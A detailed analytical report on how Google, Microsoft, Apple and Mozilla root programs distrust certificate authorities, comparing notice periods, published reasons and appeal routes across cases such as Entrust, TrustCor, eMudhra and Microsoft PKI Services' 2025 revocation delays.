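| Microsoft Disallow | Warning, even if the user installs the root | Warning, even if the user installs the root |

Users and companies can override Chrome's limit on their own machines by explicitly trusting the root, according to Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Certificates under that root then continue to work as before. Since Chrome 128, administrators have also been able to test a phase-out by starting the browser with a setting that imposes a limit of their choice and seeing which sites fail.

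A phase-out keeps websites from failing suddenly, but it leaves the original breach in place for a time. At the end of August 2026, Firmaprofesional counted 948 unexpired website certificates under the affected hierarchy, and its seven non-compliant intermediates were still valid. A commenter on the Bugzilla entry argued that the phase-out was a penalty and did not excuse the CA from fixing the problem. The commenter cited a Baseline Requirement that a CA revoke an intermediate within seven days of learning that the intermediate breaches the CA's own policy documents. Firmaprofesional, which had earlier said that immediate revocation would interrupt services unrelated to websites, replied that it was reviewing whether the rule applied. The commenter also asked Google whether a CA may leave a known breach uncorrected until the phase-out date. Google's policy doesn't address this directly.

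### How much notice each program promises

Google commits to a specific phase-out period only for certain breaches. If it finds a hierarchy that is not reserved for websites, it sets the phase-out date 90 days after detecting the violation. From 15 March 2027, the same period will apply to a CA that issues a type of certificate without first declaring in the CCADB that customers can obtain and renew it automatically.

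The 90 days run from when Google detects the breach, so the CA gets less than 90 days' notice. Google notified Firmaprofesional on 10 July 2026 and set a limit of 30 September, 82 days later, which fits a detection date of 2 July. Firmaprofesional had already started moving its new website certificates to DigiCert's platform and finished by the end of August. A CA without a partner might have found 82 days very short.

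For other failures, Google reserves the right to remove a root, limit its certificates or impose other restrictions, and its general clause on these sanctions sets no minimum notice. During one phase-out, Google warned the CAs involved that further breaches could lead to earlier removal or added restrictions, such as a limit on the domain names they could certify.

Microsoft promises less notice but covers more situations. After a security incident, it may remove or block a CA's certificates on seven days' written notice. In "Exceptional Circumstances" it may act immediately, after reasonable efforts to contact the CA. These are incidents in which Microsoft believes a compromise affects the security of many of its customers. Because the test is Microsoft's own belief, the CA cannot insist on seven days by disputing the facts. In ordinary cases the CA may use the week to propose an alternative,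 which Microsoft can reject.

An even shorter deadline applies to individual certificates. If Microsoft decides that a certificate's use or attributes conflict with its program's objectives, the CA has 24 hours to revoke it or request an exception. If Microsoft refuses the exception, the CA has another 24 hours to revoke.

Planned removals are much slower. Microsoft schedules removals it initiates for its February and August releases, and removals that a CA requests or confirms for even-numbered months. If Microsoft decides on 1 March to retire an old root without the CA's agreement, it has to wait almost six months for the next scheduled release. Microsoft doesn't explain how this calendar fits with the seven-day rule, but presumably the calendar covers routine retirements and the rule covers incidents.

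The release date may also differ from the date on which certificates lose trust. On 25 February 2025, Microsoft (2025) released a NotBefore setting for a group of roots with a cut-off of 16 April, which gave website owners 50 days to prepare. In an earlier, harsher notice, Microsoft set the cut-off at 1 March, the first day of the release month. Microsoft's March releases have usually come in the last week or so of the month, so a website owner who bought a certificate in mid-March could have had it work for a week or two and then fail.

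Apple's March 2026 slides give no notice period for removals. The spring and autumn windows Apple described are for adding roots, and they don't commit Apple to waiting for the next window before removing a root. Any binding promise would have to be in Apple's policy on GitHub. Apple has also been reluctant to accept deadlines for other decisions. According to the CA/Browser Forum minutes, a CA's representative asked at the March meeting whether Apple would decide within a fixed time, such as 30 or 60 days, when a CA sought approval to extend trust to a third party. Hollenback answered that Apple was not committing to a timeframe.

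### How a removal reaches devices

Most copies of Chrome receive a change within a day because they download the root store separately from the browser. Google can also release an update between its quarterly ones when users' safety requires it. Some companies turn off these downloads, and their machines receive a removal only with the next full browser update. This delay rarely matters for a phase-out, since Google can send out the limit weeks before it takes effect, but in an emergency removal it leaves users exposed until the update arrives.

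Microsoft has updated root certificates on Windows automatically since Windows Vista. The list of blocked certificates has its own timestamp and sequence number, and Windows downloads the list again when Microsoft changes them. Microsoft's *April 2022 Deployment Notice* (2022) describes one such refresh, in which the list's contents had not changed. For planned changes, Microsoft publishes a test package and asks the affected CAs to report within five business days whether their certificates behave as expected.

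There is less evidence about Apple. The user-written history in *Certificate Trust Store on iPhone, iPad, Mac* suggests that store changes arrive with operating-system releases, so someone who postpones an iPhone update may also postpone a removal. It lists three store versions dated 26 February, 12 March and 20 August 2025. If the list is accurate, Apple changes its store more often than its two windows for new roots require, but the version numbers don't show whether any of these changes removed a root.

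Old software limits how any vendor can withdraw trust. NotBefore and Disable don't work on versions of Windows before Windows 10, so computers running those versions still accept certificates that newer versions reject. To protect those computers, Microsoft would have to remove or disallow the root, which would also block the older certificates that a NotBefore date is meant to leave trusted.

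## What happened when the programs removed certificate authorities?

The best-documented recent case is Entrust, a large American CA, because Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft all stopped trusting its new website certificates. They chose four different dates and gave very different amounts of explanation.

### Entrust's four cut-off dates

Mozilla began questioning Entrust in public before any root program acted against it. Wilson (2024) asked the company to send a report to Mozilla's policy mailing list by 7 June 2024 and urged it to set measurable targets for getting customers to use tools that replace faulty certificates automatically. Entrust sent a report and then a revised version.

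Google announced its decision on 27 June. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) listed nine kinds of failure by Entrust, with 36 links to examples. Entrust had broken the Baseline Requirements, in some cases wilfully. It had filed late and incomplete incident reports, failed to keep its promises, and often blamed others for its mistakes. Dickson traced this behavior back more than six years and found the revised report only "superficially improved".

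Google argued that Entrust kept making mistakes and didn't learn from them, and that any CA with such a record puts the whole web at risk. None of the nine complaints concerns a stolen key or a certificate issued to an impostor. Google was judging Entrust's character as much as its security, but outsiders can use the links to check the facts behind that judgement.

Google first set the cut-off at 31 October, 126 days after the announcement. In September it moved the date to 11 November to coincide with the release of Chrome 131. This gave Entrust's customers 137 days.

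Mozilla followed on 31 July with a cut-off of 30 November. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) explained that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and then broken. Mike Shaver, a participant on the list, asked why Mozilla had not used Google's date. He worried that site owners would test a certificate in one browser and wrongly assume that it worked in the other. Nobody answered his question in that thread.

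Apple chose 15 November as its cut-off, and seems to have told the public only after that date. Tim Callan said in *Root Causes 458* (2025), a podcast from Entrust's rival CA Sectigo, that the notice came with version 15.2 of Apple's software, nearly a month after the cut-off. The exact date of the notice is uncertain, because Entrust told its customers about it while the change was still only in test versions.

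The late notice hardly mattered for websites, because Chrome was already rejecting new Entrust certificates. But no other program had acted against Entrust's email certificates, so someone who bought one on 20 November could have tested it on an iPhone, seen it work, and had it fail after the next software update. Certificates for displaying a company's logo beside its emails had the same problem. Word to the Wise's *Stop using Entrust for your BIMI Certificates* (2024) advised anyone who had bought one from Entrust after 15 November to replace it as soon as possible, and probably to ask for a refund.

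Apple explained much less than Google or Mozilla. Apple's *Changes to Certification Authorities and certificates* lists ten Entrust roots and the uses Apple no longer trusts them for. Its only explanation is a general sentence about CAs that have "issues related to its compliance and engagement" with Apple's requirements and industry standards. That sentence also covers four other CAs on the page.

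Microsoft was the last to act against Entrust. In February 2025 it gave 50 days' notice that it would restrict 14 Entrust roots, five more than Mozilla had listed, and it gave no reasons. However, Callan had already described a draft of the change in a podcast broadcast on 19 January, 87 days before the 16 April cut-off, so people in the industry had more warning than the public notice provided.

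For several months, whether a new Entrust certificate worked depended on the browser. Chrome rejected a website certificate issued on 20 November 2024, and so did Safari once Apple's update arrived, but Firefox and Edge accepted it. A certificate issued two weeks later also failed in Firefox but still worked in Edge.

The programs can agree on dates when they plan ahead. On the same day in April 2026, Google and Mozilla withdrew website trust from an old root belonging to SwissSign, a Swiss CA. Both were following their schedules for retiring old keys, and SwissSign already had a replacement root in both stores.

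### What became of Entrust and its customers

Google advised website owners to move to another CA as soon as they reasonably could, but said they could postpone the move by getting a new Entrust certificate before the cut-off. At the time, website certificates could last up to 398 days, so one issued on the last permitted day could have worked in Chrome until mid-December 2025.

Some customers did not need to act. Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers*, for example, told its customers that the change could affect them only if they had uploaded their own Entrust certificate, because Cloudflare did not obtain certificates from Entrust.

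Entrust kept many of its other customers by selling them another CA's certificates. By 31 July 2024 it had reached an agreement with SSL.com, an American CA. Entrust would vet the organisations that applied, while SSL.com would check that they controlled their domains, issue and revoke the certificates, and take responsibility for any incident. Mozilla supported the arrangement. On the mailing list, Entrust's Bruce Morton called Mozilla's decision against Entrust disappointing but promised to continue with the improvement plan.

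Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in January 2025, before it could benefit from that plan. In *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025), a thread on Mozilla's policy list, Jeremy Rowley asked which company would maintain the systems customers used to order certificates. Sectigo agreed to replace Entrust email certificates that no longer worked on Apple devices at no extra charge.

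Callan thought Google's announcement had "more or less sealed the fate" of Entrust's website certificates. His opinion is hardly neutral, since Sectigo was a competitor and was about to buy the business. But the dates support it, because Entrust had already turned to SSL.com by the end of July 2024, when neither Apple nor Microsoft had published a decision.

Entrust's clients also included another CA, Izenpe, which serves the Basque public administration and had hired Entrust in July 2023 to build a new system and root. The root was ready in September 2024 and was audited in October, but in November Izenpe told Entrust that the solution had a problem. Izenpe then asked the browser makers to keep its 2007 root for another year, until April 2027. According to clopez, reporting for Firmaprofesional, Google instead phased out the root while Izenpe moved its website certificates to an outside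 provider. The Entrust decision may not have caused Izenpe's difficulty, but a CA that relies on another CA for a new root can run out of time if the project fails.

The phase-out also had side effects on software other than browsers. SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, found it more disruptive than the programs had intended and argued that limiting certificates' expiry dates would have worked better than limiting their start dates. Under either rule, the last Entrust certificate eventually expires, and the vendor can then delete the root without breaking a site. But a phase-out leaves existing certificates unaffected only if every program that uses the list applies the date correctly.

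### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telephone company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. The cut-off was 31 July, which gave their customers 62 days' notice, less than half of what Entrust's customers had received.

Google also gave much less detail this time. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) refers to "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year" and a loss of integrity. Google's blog post added compliance failures, unmet commitments to improve, and no measurable progress. Google made the same general accusations against both CAs and linked to no particular incident. Each company's incident reports are on Bugzilla, but a reader cannot tell which of them persuaded Google, or whether the two CAs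 had behaved equally badly.

Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a commentary published on the day of the announcement, describes "a weary nod of recognition" at the news and presents it as another case of CAs failing to absorb a basic principle. That suggests the decision did not surprise people who followed the industry closely, though a website owner in Taipei or Budapest would have been less likely to expect it.

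Some of those owners were probably public bodies. Google told owners they could check whether the change affected them by looking for certain names in the certificate's issuer field. The list included the two companies' names and the Chinese name of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. A private company in California thus set a deadline for certificates issued in a government's name, and its notice contains no special provision for them.

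Apple had already restricted Netlock, with a cut-off of 15 November 2024 for the CA's website and email certificates, more than six months before Google's announcement. NETLOCK (2024) told customers that Apple had "recently informed" it of the change. The message refers to 18 October as a future date, so Apple must have given Netlock at least about four weeks' notice. This complicates the criticism of Apple in the Entrust case, since a CA may hear from Apple well before the public does.

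Netlock offered customers a discount to renew by 30 October, so that their new certificates would be issued before the cut-off. It would not change a certificate's details when renewing it or speed up an order, and it disclaimed liability for damage if customers applied later. It also warned that only Windows was guaranteed to trust certificates issued after the cut-off. The warning was broader than Apple's action, because Chrome used its own list on Macs and Android phones and accepted new Netlock certificates until the following summer.

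Apple's page lists no Chunghwa root. It is unclear how Mozilla and Microsoft responded to Google's decision on either Chunghwa or Netlock, although Netlock's warning implies that the company was still relying on Microsoft's trust in October 2024. According to the CA/Browser Forum, two Chunghwa representatives attended its March 2026 meeting, seven months after Chrome's cut-off.

### eMudhra and the other cases of 2026

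The most serious case of 2026 involved eMudhra, the Indian company behind the emSign brand. On 17 October a security researcher reported that eMudhra had created eight intermediate keys with almost no randomness. Each private key therefore had few possible values, so an attacker could easily work out the keys and use those meant for websites to impersonate any site.

According to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), Google immediately blocked the affected website intermediates through CRLSet, a list of revoked certificates that it sends to Chrome separately from browser updates. It then removed one of eMudhra's two roots from the store. Google did not use a phase-out because an attacker with the key could have issued their own certificates before any cut-off date.

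Websites with certificates under the eMudhra root had to replace them immediately. eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (27 October 2026) explains how to find affected certificates and check other applications that might stop trusting them.

The decision about the second root was harder because nobody had shown that its keys were weak. Google, other root programs and members of the public asked eMudhra how it generated and managed its keys. The company announced that it would leave the global market for website certificates and move its customers to other CAs. Google found that eMudhra's answers did not "convincingly prove" that the danger was limited to the eight known keys, and decided to phase out the second root as well.

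Google was therefore willing to act on what eMudhra had failed to show. This seems reasonable after eight weak keys, since outsiders cannot inspect the rest and a mistake would expose every Chrome user. The standard is also demanding, because a CA with poor records could fail it even if its remaining keys were sound.

Firmaprofesional, the Spanish CA that accepted a phase-out in the summer of 2026, has since decided to go further than Google required. In its full incident report, it committed to asking every relevant browser program to remove the root, effective 19 October 2026.

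In these cases, one program's decision was enough to change the CA's business. Entrust sold its public certificate business, Firmaprofesional and Izenpe turned to outside providers, and eMudhra is sending its customers elsewhere. Customers could continue operating because other CAs sold a nearly identical product.

On 3 December 2026, Google announced a different kind of withdrawal in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting every CA key of a common type called ECDSA P-256. Google wants to speed up the move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers, citing "increased urgency", and does not accuse any CA of misconduct.

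The change will be harsher for websites than the Entrust phase-out. Any certificate with a P-256 CA key in its chain will produce a full-page warning after the date, even if the CA issued it long before the announcement. Website owners have 102 days to get a replacement from a CA with a different type of key. Google says it has contacted all the affected CAs.

Even a careful CA could have trouble anticipating this. At the March 2026 Forum meeting, Dustin Hollenback of Apple said that recent applicants to Apple's program had mostly used either P-256 keys or larger keys of an older type. Some of those CAs may therefore have applied to Apple with a new root that Chrome will reject a year later.

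### Apple's action against WoSign and its later removals

Apple withdrew trust from WoSign, a Chinese CA, which shows that a vendor can act against a CA it has never admitted. WoSign had no root in Apple's store in 2016, but its certificates worked on Apple devices because StartCom and Comodo, which Apple did trust, had signed a certificate for one of its intermediate CAs.

At the end of September 2016, Apple announced that it would block that intermediate, saying that WoSign had repeatedly failed to control how it issued certificates. To avoid breaking existing websites, Apple continued to accept the intermediate's certificates that were in public logs by 19 September. It later also rejected certificates dated 1 December 2016 or later from WoSign's and StartCom's roots.

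In both the September measure against WoSign and the Entrust case, Apple chose a date that had already passed. Apple had a good reason to do this with WoSign, because advance warning would have given an unreliable CA time to add more certificates to the logs. The reason is harder to see with Entrust, since Google and Mozilla had both given months of notice and none of Google's published complaints involved an immediate danger to users.

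Apple also explained more in 2016, when it at least named the kind of failure. Its current page covers Entrust, Netlock, the Spanish CA Camerfirma, the Israeli CA ComSign and the Austrian company e-commerce monitoring, all with cut-offs in June or November 2024. For each of them, Apple states which certificates will stop working but not what the CA did wrong.

The page is still better than having to compare lists of roots. When Apple released new versions of its desktop and phone software in 2016, The SSL Store's *Changes to Trusted Root Certificates in Mac OS Sierra and iOS 10* identified the changes by comparing the new list with the previous one. At the time, Apple sorted certificates into those it trusted, those it blocked, and those the device would ask the user about. The retailer described Apple's program as one of the hardest in the industry to work with.

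Apple also brought forward the removal of five old Symantec roots, including some under the VeriSign name. It had planned to remove them in 2023, but DigiCert told customers that the new date was 31 January 2022. Unlike the Entrust action, this was a complete removal, so anything still relying on those roots would stop working on Apple's systems. Customers who had planned around the original date lost about a year or more of preparation time.

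### Microsoft's 2015 list and the VeriSign root

Microsoft's largest set of removals came from a change in its rules. In June 2015 it published stricter technical and auditing requirements, and on 17 December it announced 20 removals for January 2016. Microsoft said the CAs had either chosen to leave or would not meet the new requirements.

Microsoft put all the CAs it was removing in a single list under that explanation, so customers couldn't tell whether a CA had failed an audit or lost interest in the program. The difference matters a good deal to a CA because its business depends on being trusted.

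Certigna, a French CA, was on the list and said that its inclusion was a misunderstanding. It is unclear whether Microsoft accepted this, or how the mistake arose if there was one. The listing did not put Certigna out of business, since the company was still filing incident reports in August 2025. But its customers had only between 15 and 45 days before the removal, over the New Year holidays, to decide whether to believe Microsoft or Certigna.

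The CAs had known the new requirements for about six months, but they may not have known that Microsoft had judged them unable to comply. In the announcement, Microsoft said it had worked directly with the CAs to help them understand the rules, but it did not say when it told each one that it would be on the list.

Reports from August 2023 said that some Windows software stopped working after Microsoft disabled an old VeriSign root. This later episode is harder to confirm, but it is plausible because the exception under Disable doesn't cover software signed without a timestamp. It is not established how many programs failed, what warning Microsoft gave, or whether it reversed the change.

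Similar trouble can come from outside the root program. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* describes how an update to Microsoft's anti-malware tool caused it to wrongly flag two DigiCert roots as a severe threat and quarantine them. Users thought their computers were infected. Nobody had decided to distrust DigiCert, but for computer owners the effect was much the same as a removal by the root program. This is a reason to check any report of a "removed" root before blaming the program.

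### TrustCor before four programs

TrustCor, a small CA registered in Panama, lost trust because of its connections to other companies. In November 2022 the Washington Post reported researchers' findings that TrustCor shared officers with a company that had paid app developers to include data-harvesting code and had links to an American surveillance contractor. TrustCor denied wrongdoing, and nobody produced a certificate it had issued improperly.

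On 8 November, Mozilla questioned TrustCor on Mozilla's public mailing list. TrustCor replied at length, and outsiders challenged its answers. On 30 November, Mozilla announced that it would reject TrustCor certificates issued after that day, because the risk of keeping TrustCor outweighed the benefit to users. TrustCor had no advance notice of the cut-off, but it had had 22 days to defend itself in public.

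Microsoft reportedly chose 1 November as its cut-off, a week before the public discussion began. If so, its date was the earliest of the four programs', and Microsoft retroactively stopped trusting any certificate bought in the first weeks of November. It is unclear what Microsoft told TrustCor, or when.

Google acted later but more strictly. It removed TrustCor's roots in Chrome 111, released in March 2023, so existing certificates failed along with new ones. Google said publicly that it had lost confidence in TrustCor's ability to protect Chrome's users. Apple's response is unclear. Its list of withdrawals begins in June 2024 and doesn't include TrustCor, so it doesn't show whether Apple acted earlier or had ever trusted the roots for websites.

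The four programs had the same newspaper article and mailing-list discussion, but only Mozilla let the public follow the argument from the first question to the decision. Mozilla's process was also quick, taking about three weeks, whereas Chrome's users waited about four months for protection. The CA was small and had few customers, which made a quick decision easier, and Mozilla spent longer on Entrust.

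### Dates, notice and reasons

The days in the table run from the first public announcement to the last day the program accepted newly issued certificates, or to the removal if there was no such day. The notice to the CA is a minimum wherever the vendor could have written to it privately beforehand. "Not established" means there is a gap in the evidence, not that the vendor did nothing.

| Case | Program | Days from announcement to effect | Notice to the CA | Reasons published? |
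|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's list, 2015 | Microsoft | 15 to 45 | New rules known for about six months; notice of listing not established | General; did not separate failures from voluntary exits |
| WoSign intermediate, 2016 | Apple | None; existing certificates had to be in logs by an earlier date | Not established | Yes, briefly |
| TrustCor, 2022 | Microsoft | None; cut-off reportedly 1 November | Not established | Not established |
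| TrustCor, 2022 | Mozilla | 0 | None of the date, after 22 days of public discussion | Yes |
| TrustCor, 2023 | Chrome | Not established | Not established | Yes, briefly |
| TrustCor | Apple | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| VeriSign root, 2023 | Microsoft | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Entrust, 2024 | Chrome | 137 | At least 137 days | Yes, with 36 links |
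| Entrust, 2024 | Mozilla | 122 | At least 122 days | Yes |
| Entrust, 2024 | Apple | None; cut-off apparently came first | Not established | One general sentence |
| Entrust, 2025 | Microsoft | 50 | Draft known in the industry 87 days before | No |
| Netlock, 2024 | Apple | Not established | About four weeks or more | One general sentence |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Chrome | 62 | At least 62 days | General, with no incidents named |
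| Chunghwa Telecom | Apple, Mozilla, Microsoft | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Netlock | Mozilla, Microsoft | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Firmaprofesional, 2026 | Chrome | 79, from the CA's own public report | 82 days | Yes, in the CA's report |
| eMudhra's weak keys, 2026 | Chrome | None; immediate block | Not established | Yes |

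## What explanation, appeal and outside check exist?

Google supported its decision on Entrust with 36 links, while Apple gave one general sentence. Each company largely chose how much to explain. Google and Microsoft both reserve the right to refuse a CA without giving a reason, and neither offers an appeal to anyone outside the company. Apple's representatives have not described such an appeal either. The restraints on the vendors are mostly informal, and they protect a large CA already in a root store far better than one trying to get in.

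### Reasons for refusals, admissions and removals

A refused CA has the weakest claim to an explanation. The Chrome Root Program tells applicants that it may reject a request as it sees fit and "is not obligated to justify any inclusion decision". Microsoft goes further, reserving the right on its current application page to leave a CA out "for any reason or no reason at all".

Google says it will reject any request that is incomplete, inaccurate or short of its minimum requirements, so a CA with a faulty request can guess what went wrong. The reason is harder to guess when the request is in order and Google has decided that the CA's value doesn't exceed its risk. Google offers examples of behavior that shows value and of factors that may lead to rejection, but neither list limits what it can consider. It also warns applicants not to expect coaching beyond what it has published.

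Apple's binding terms are in the policy it keeps on GitHub. At the CA/Browser Forum's March 2026 meeting, Dustin Hollenback of Apple said that a review can take significant time and may end in rejection, but he did not commit to explaining rejections. The SSL Store reported that a CA left the business around 2016 over Apple's root store. That CA was TURKTRUST, a Turkish company, and outsiders still cannot tell whether Apple ever refused it.

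Mozilla also reserves the right not to include a particular CA, for example because the CA has put users at undue risk. But it does so in *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations*, a page of guidance on when to deny or remove a CA, which it wrote to make difficult decisions "more deterministic". A refused CA can at least compare its own record with that guidance.

Admitting a CA exposes users to more risk than refusing one, but it draws fewer complaints because the CA got what it wanted. Wilson wrote that the CCADB's new public case reports let reviewers see the same data the root programs rely on. The reports still don't show which part of a CA's case for inclusion persuaded Google, or what risk Google weighed against it.

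Google promises to evaluate the broader context of an incident before it removes a CA. It doesn't promise to publish that evaluation, although it usually posts some explanation. When Microsoft gives a CA seven days' notice after a security incident, it has to state only its "intentions", not its reasons.

The seven days may also be shorter in practice, because under Microsoft's program requirements notice takes effect when Microsoft sends the email, whether or not anyone at the CA has read it. Members also agree that Microsoft may contact customers who could suffer substantially from a pending removal. This helps the customers prepare, but they may hear of the removal while the CA is still arguing against it.

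| Decision | Google | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Short public notice | Notice of the release | Roots arrive in a software release |
| Refusal | Tells the CA; no duty to justify | Emails the CA; needs no reason | Duty to give reasons not established |
| Removal | Usually a public explanation, in varying detail | Notice of intentions; public reasons general or absent | One general sentence on its current list |
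| New rules | Drafts sent to members; final text public | Public comments on GitHub | Survey of members |

### What a CA can do about a decision

Microsoft alone decides whether to accept a CA's proposed alternative to removal or grant an exception to a 24-hour revocation order. Microsoft says it judges alternatives by whether they are in its customers' best interest. When Certigna said its inclusion on Microsoft's 2015 removal list was a misunderstanding, it had to persuade Microsoft itself.

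After an incident, Microsoft may require a CA to hire a third-party investigator, or reject the CA's existing audit and demand a new one, in both cases at the CA's expense. No comparable investigator examines Microsoft's own decision about the CA.

Google decides at its sole discretion what a rejected CA may do next, depending on the reason for the rejection. It may let the CA reapply, but the CA has no right to do so. Members have somewhat more flexibility, because Google can extend several of its deadlines case by case, mostly for CAs that planned ahead.

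Neither Google's nor Microsoft's published procedures provide for review by an independent person, or even by a second team within the company. A CA that believes the program's staff have misread a document can write to them and ask for a correction. If the staff disagree, the matter ends there unless the CA goes to court.

It is unclear whether any CA has sued one of the three vendors over a refusal or removal, or complained to a competition authority. Courts have intervened in related disputes, however. In 2024 a temporary restraining order delayed DigiCert's revocation of some faulty certificates by five days, although the rules required revocation within 24 hours. The order bound a CA, not a root program, but it shows that a judge can act within the time these decisions take. A CA facing distrust could ask for a similar order against a vendor.

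Contract law would help member CAs more than applicants. Microsoft requires every CA to sign a contract before it joins, so a member might argue that Microsoft broke the terms, for instance by giving only three days' notice in an ordinary case. An applicant signs nothing until Microsoft has approved it, so it would have little basis for a claim. Courts in some places expect a company to use contractual discretion in good faith, but a clause that allows refusal for no reason makes bad faith hard to prove.

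Competition law applies even without a contract. In the EU, a dominant company may not abuse its position to shut out others. Chrome's store covers nearly two-thirds of human web traffic, but an excluded CA would still have to show that the vendor was dominant in the relevant market and that the exclusion harmed competition. The vendor would reply that it was protecting users. That defence would be strong against a CA with a record like Entrust's, but weaker if the vendor had excused the same failures in its own CA.

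EU law on digital identity comes closest to what the programs lack. The revised eIDAS regulation of 2024 requires browser makers to recognise a special class of website certificate that only providers supervised by a national authority can issue. A browser maker may still take precautions against such a certificate if it has substantiated security concerns. It must then explain them in writing to the European Commission, the national authority and the CA, among others. The authority investigates, and if it lets the certificate keep its special status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

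The regulation thus creates a duty to give reasons and an outside reviewer, but it covers only one class of certificate. Its preamble also leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure and encrypt web traffic, so a browser might recognise the certificate as proof of a company's identity without trusting the CA's root for ordinary connections.

### Microsoft's own CA in 2025

The lack of an outside reviewer matters more because Apple, Google and Microsoft all run CAs. Each company's root program sets rules for its own CA and that CA's competitors. In 2025 a clerical error at Microsoft PKI Services, which issues certificates for Microsoft's cloud services, tested this arrangement.

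In July 2024 Microsoft PKI Services published a new version of its policy document with a copying mistake. According to the document, certificates with RSA keys, a common type, did not carry a setting called keyEncipherment, which allows a key to encrypt other keys, but they had always carried it. The unit replaced the document in April 2025, and four days later a researcher reported the mismatch. By then the unit had issued 100,322,979 certificates that contradicted its policy, of which about 75 million were still valid.

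The mistake put no website at risk, but the Baseline Requirements make no exception for harmless errors. A CA must revoke a certificate within five days of learning that it doesn't match the CA's policy document. Microsoft PKI Services missed that deadline and did not open a public report about the delay until 9 May, two weeks after the researcher's email.

The unit explained that revoking 75 million certificates at once would have produced revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, too large for many programs to process. CAs publish these lists, and software relies partly on them to learn which certificates have been revoked. The unit could have avoided the problem by splitting its lists into smaller ones, but it had only started to build that feature in November 2024. It could also have revoked the four intermediates that had issued the certificates, but it had no replacements ready that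 older devices would trust, and it estimated that such devices accounted for 4% of the traffic to its services.

Microsoft PKI Services decided to revoke the certificates in weekly batches from 28 May to 15 November. A commenter called Wayne calculated from the published plan that the unit would revoke about 15 million certificates and let 56 million expire. By September it had revoked 9.8 million, while 47.3 million had expired before being revoked. The unit also prioritized certificates that were close to expiry, because they would soon drop off the revocation lists and make room for others. Another commenter, Lijun Liao, objected that this made the revocations nearly pointless, and suggested starting with the small share of certificates that websites were still using. The unit acknowledged that its approach might have "limited operational impact".

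Chrome's staff questioned the unit closely over several months. They pointed out that Microsoft had advised its own customers as early as 2014 to split revocation lists. The unit partly disputed the comparison because the older method worked differently. Chrome's staff also said the unit seemed unprepared to follow the Baseline Requirements, and asked why they should not conclude that it was putting its customers' needs first. Wilson, for Mozilla, asked for firm commitments to certificates that last 30 days or less, which reduce the need for revocation.

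In response to this pressure, the unit moved its target for finishing the migration to new intermediates from April 2026 to the end of February. It also planned to cut the default life of its certificates to 100 days in September 2025 and to 47 days in March 2026, though customers could ask for longer. Neither Google nor Mozilla announced any restriction on the unit's certificates during the exchange in spring and summer 2025.

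Some participants thought a smaller CA would have fared worse. One called Microsoft "too-big-to-fail" and argued that delayed revocations had been a major reason for distrusting other CAs. Another asked whether cloud providers and browser makers should run public CAs at all, given the conflicts of interest.

One of Entrust's incidents in 2024 also began with misplaced text in a policy document, and it affected just over 6,000 certificates. Google acted on a record of more than six years, not on that incident alone.

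Let's Encrypt is a better test because no browser maker owns it. In 2021 it found that its certificates were valid for one second longer than its policy allowed. Wayne put the number of affected certificates at 185 million. Let's Encrypt decided not to revoke them, arguing that revocation would not benefit the web, and it stayed in the root stores. A large CA that makes a harmless error can therefore avoid severe punishment even if no browser maker owns it. The two cases are better evidence that size protects a CA than that ownership does.

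Microsoft PKI Services answered the charge of favouritism by saying that Microsoft's root program operates independently of it. Outsiders have little means of checking this, and it is unclear what, if anything, the root program asked of PKI Services. PKI Services also said that it was not presenting its slow revocation as a standard for other CAs.

At one point in the argument, Microsoft PKI Services cited a recommendation by Microsoft's own root program as a reason to keep its revocation lists under 10 megabytes. A commenter noted that the recommendation was not a requirement. Chrome's staff listed other CAs with larger lists, including one of 99 megabytes, and said they knew of no problems with them. Microsoft PKI Services later reported that a list of about 5 megabytes had caused failures on some Android devices, so its caution had some basis beyond the recommendation.

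A smaller incident that summer supports the unit's claim that scale was the main obstacle. On 24 July 2025, through monitoring it had added after the larger incident, the unit found 784 certificates that lacked a field required by its own policy document but optional under the Baseline Requirements. It stopped issuing such certificates the same day and, within about 35 hours, revoked all those that had not expired (Microsoft PKI Services, 2025).

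The unit was slower to follow up. It promised an automatic check for such errors by 30 September, then postponed it six times, finally to 9 January 2026. It also learned on 29 December that test certificates for two of its roots had expired, but didn't open a public report until 6 January, missing the 72-hour deadline. Microsoft PKI Services (2026) filed a separate report about the delay.

The best protection against favouritism may be that a vendor's CA also needs the other vendors' trust. Microsoft could excuse its own CA in Windows and Edge, but the certificates would be of little use if Chrome and Safari rejected them. Google's CA likewise depends on Microsoft and Apple. Vendors could also be reluctant to punish a rival's CA for fear that the rival would do the same to theirs. Nothing in the 2025 exchanges shows that this fear influenced Google, whose questions were among the sharpest.

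### What outsiders can check

Unpaid readers did a lot of work in the Microsoft threads. Wayne noticed that Microsoft PKI Services' weekly totals did not add up, and the unit admitted that it had posted one week's figures twice and confused readers by reporting weekly instead of cumulative numbers. Wayne also found a warning in a spreadsheet that a company-wide restriction on changes might interfere with revocations for a week in October. The unit then had to explain publicly that the restriction would not stop the revocations.

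This scrutiny falls mainly on CAs. A root program that refuses a CA doesn't have to open a similar thread, and its staff can ignore questions about their own decisions. The public record still helps outsiders judge the vendors, since anyone can compare what a CA did with the punishment it received. It is least useful for judging decisions about applicants, which may have few incidents on record.

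Much of the new openness in 2026 also concerns CAs. Goodley proposed that from April Microsoft require CAs in its program to disclose all incidents in Bugzilla, even minor procedural ones. Under Microsoft's older rules, CAs emailed the company a form. At the March meeting, Goodley said a Bugzilla entry would be enough unless the CA had sensitive information it could not publish. The change lets outsiders see failures that previously only Microsoft might have known about, but it doesn't require Microsoft to say how it responded.

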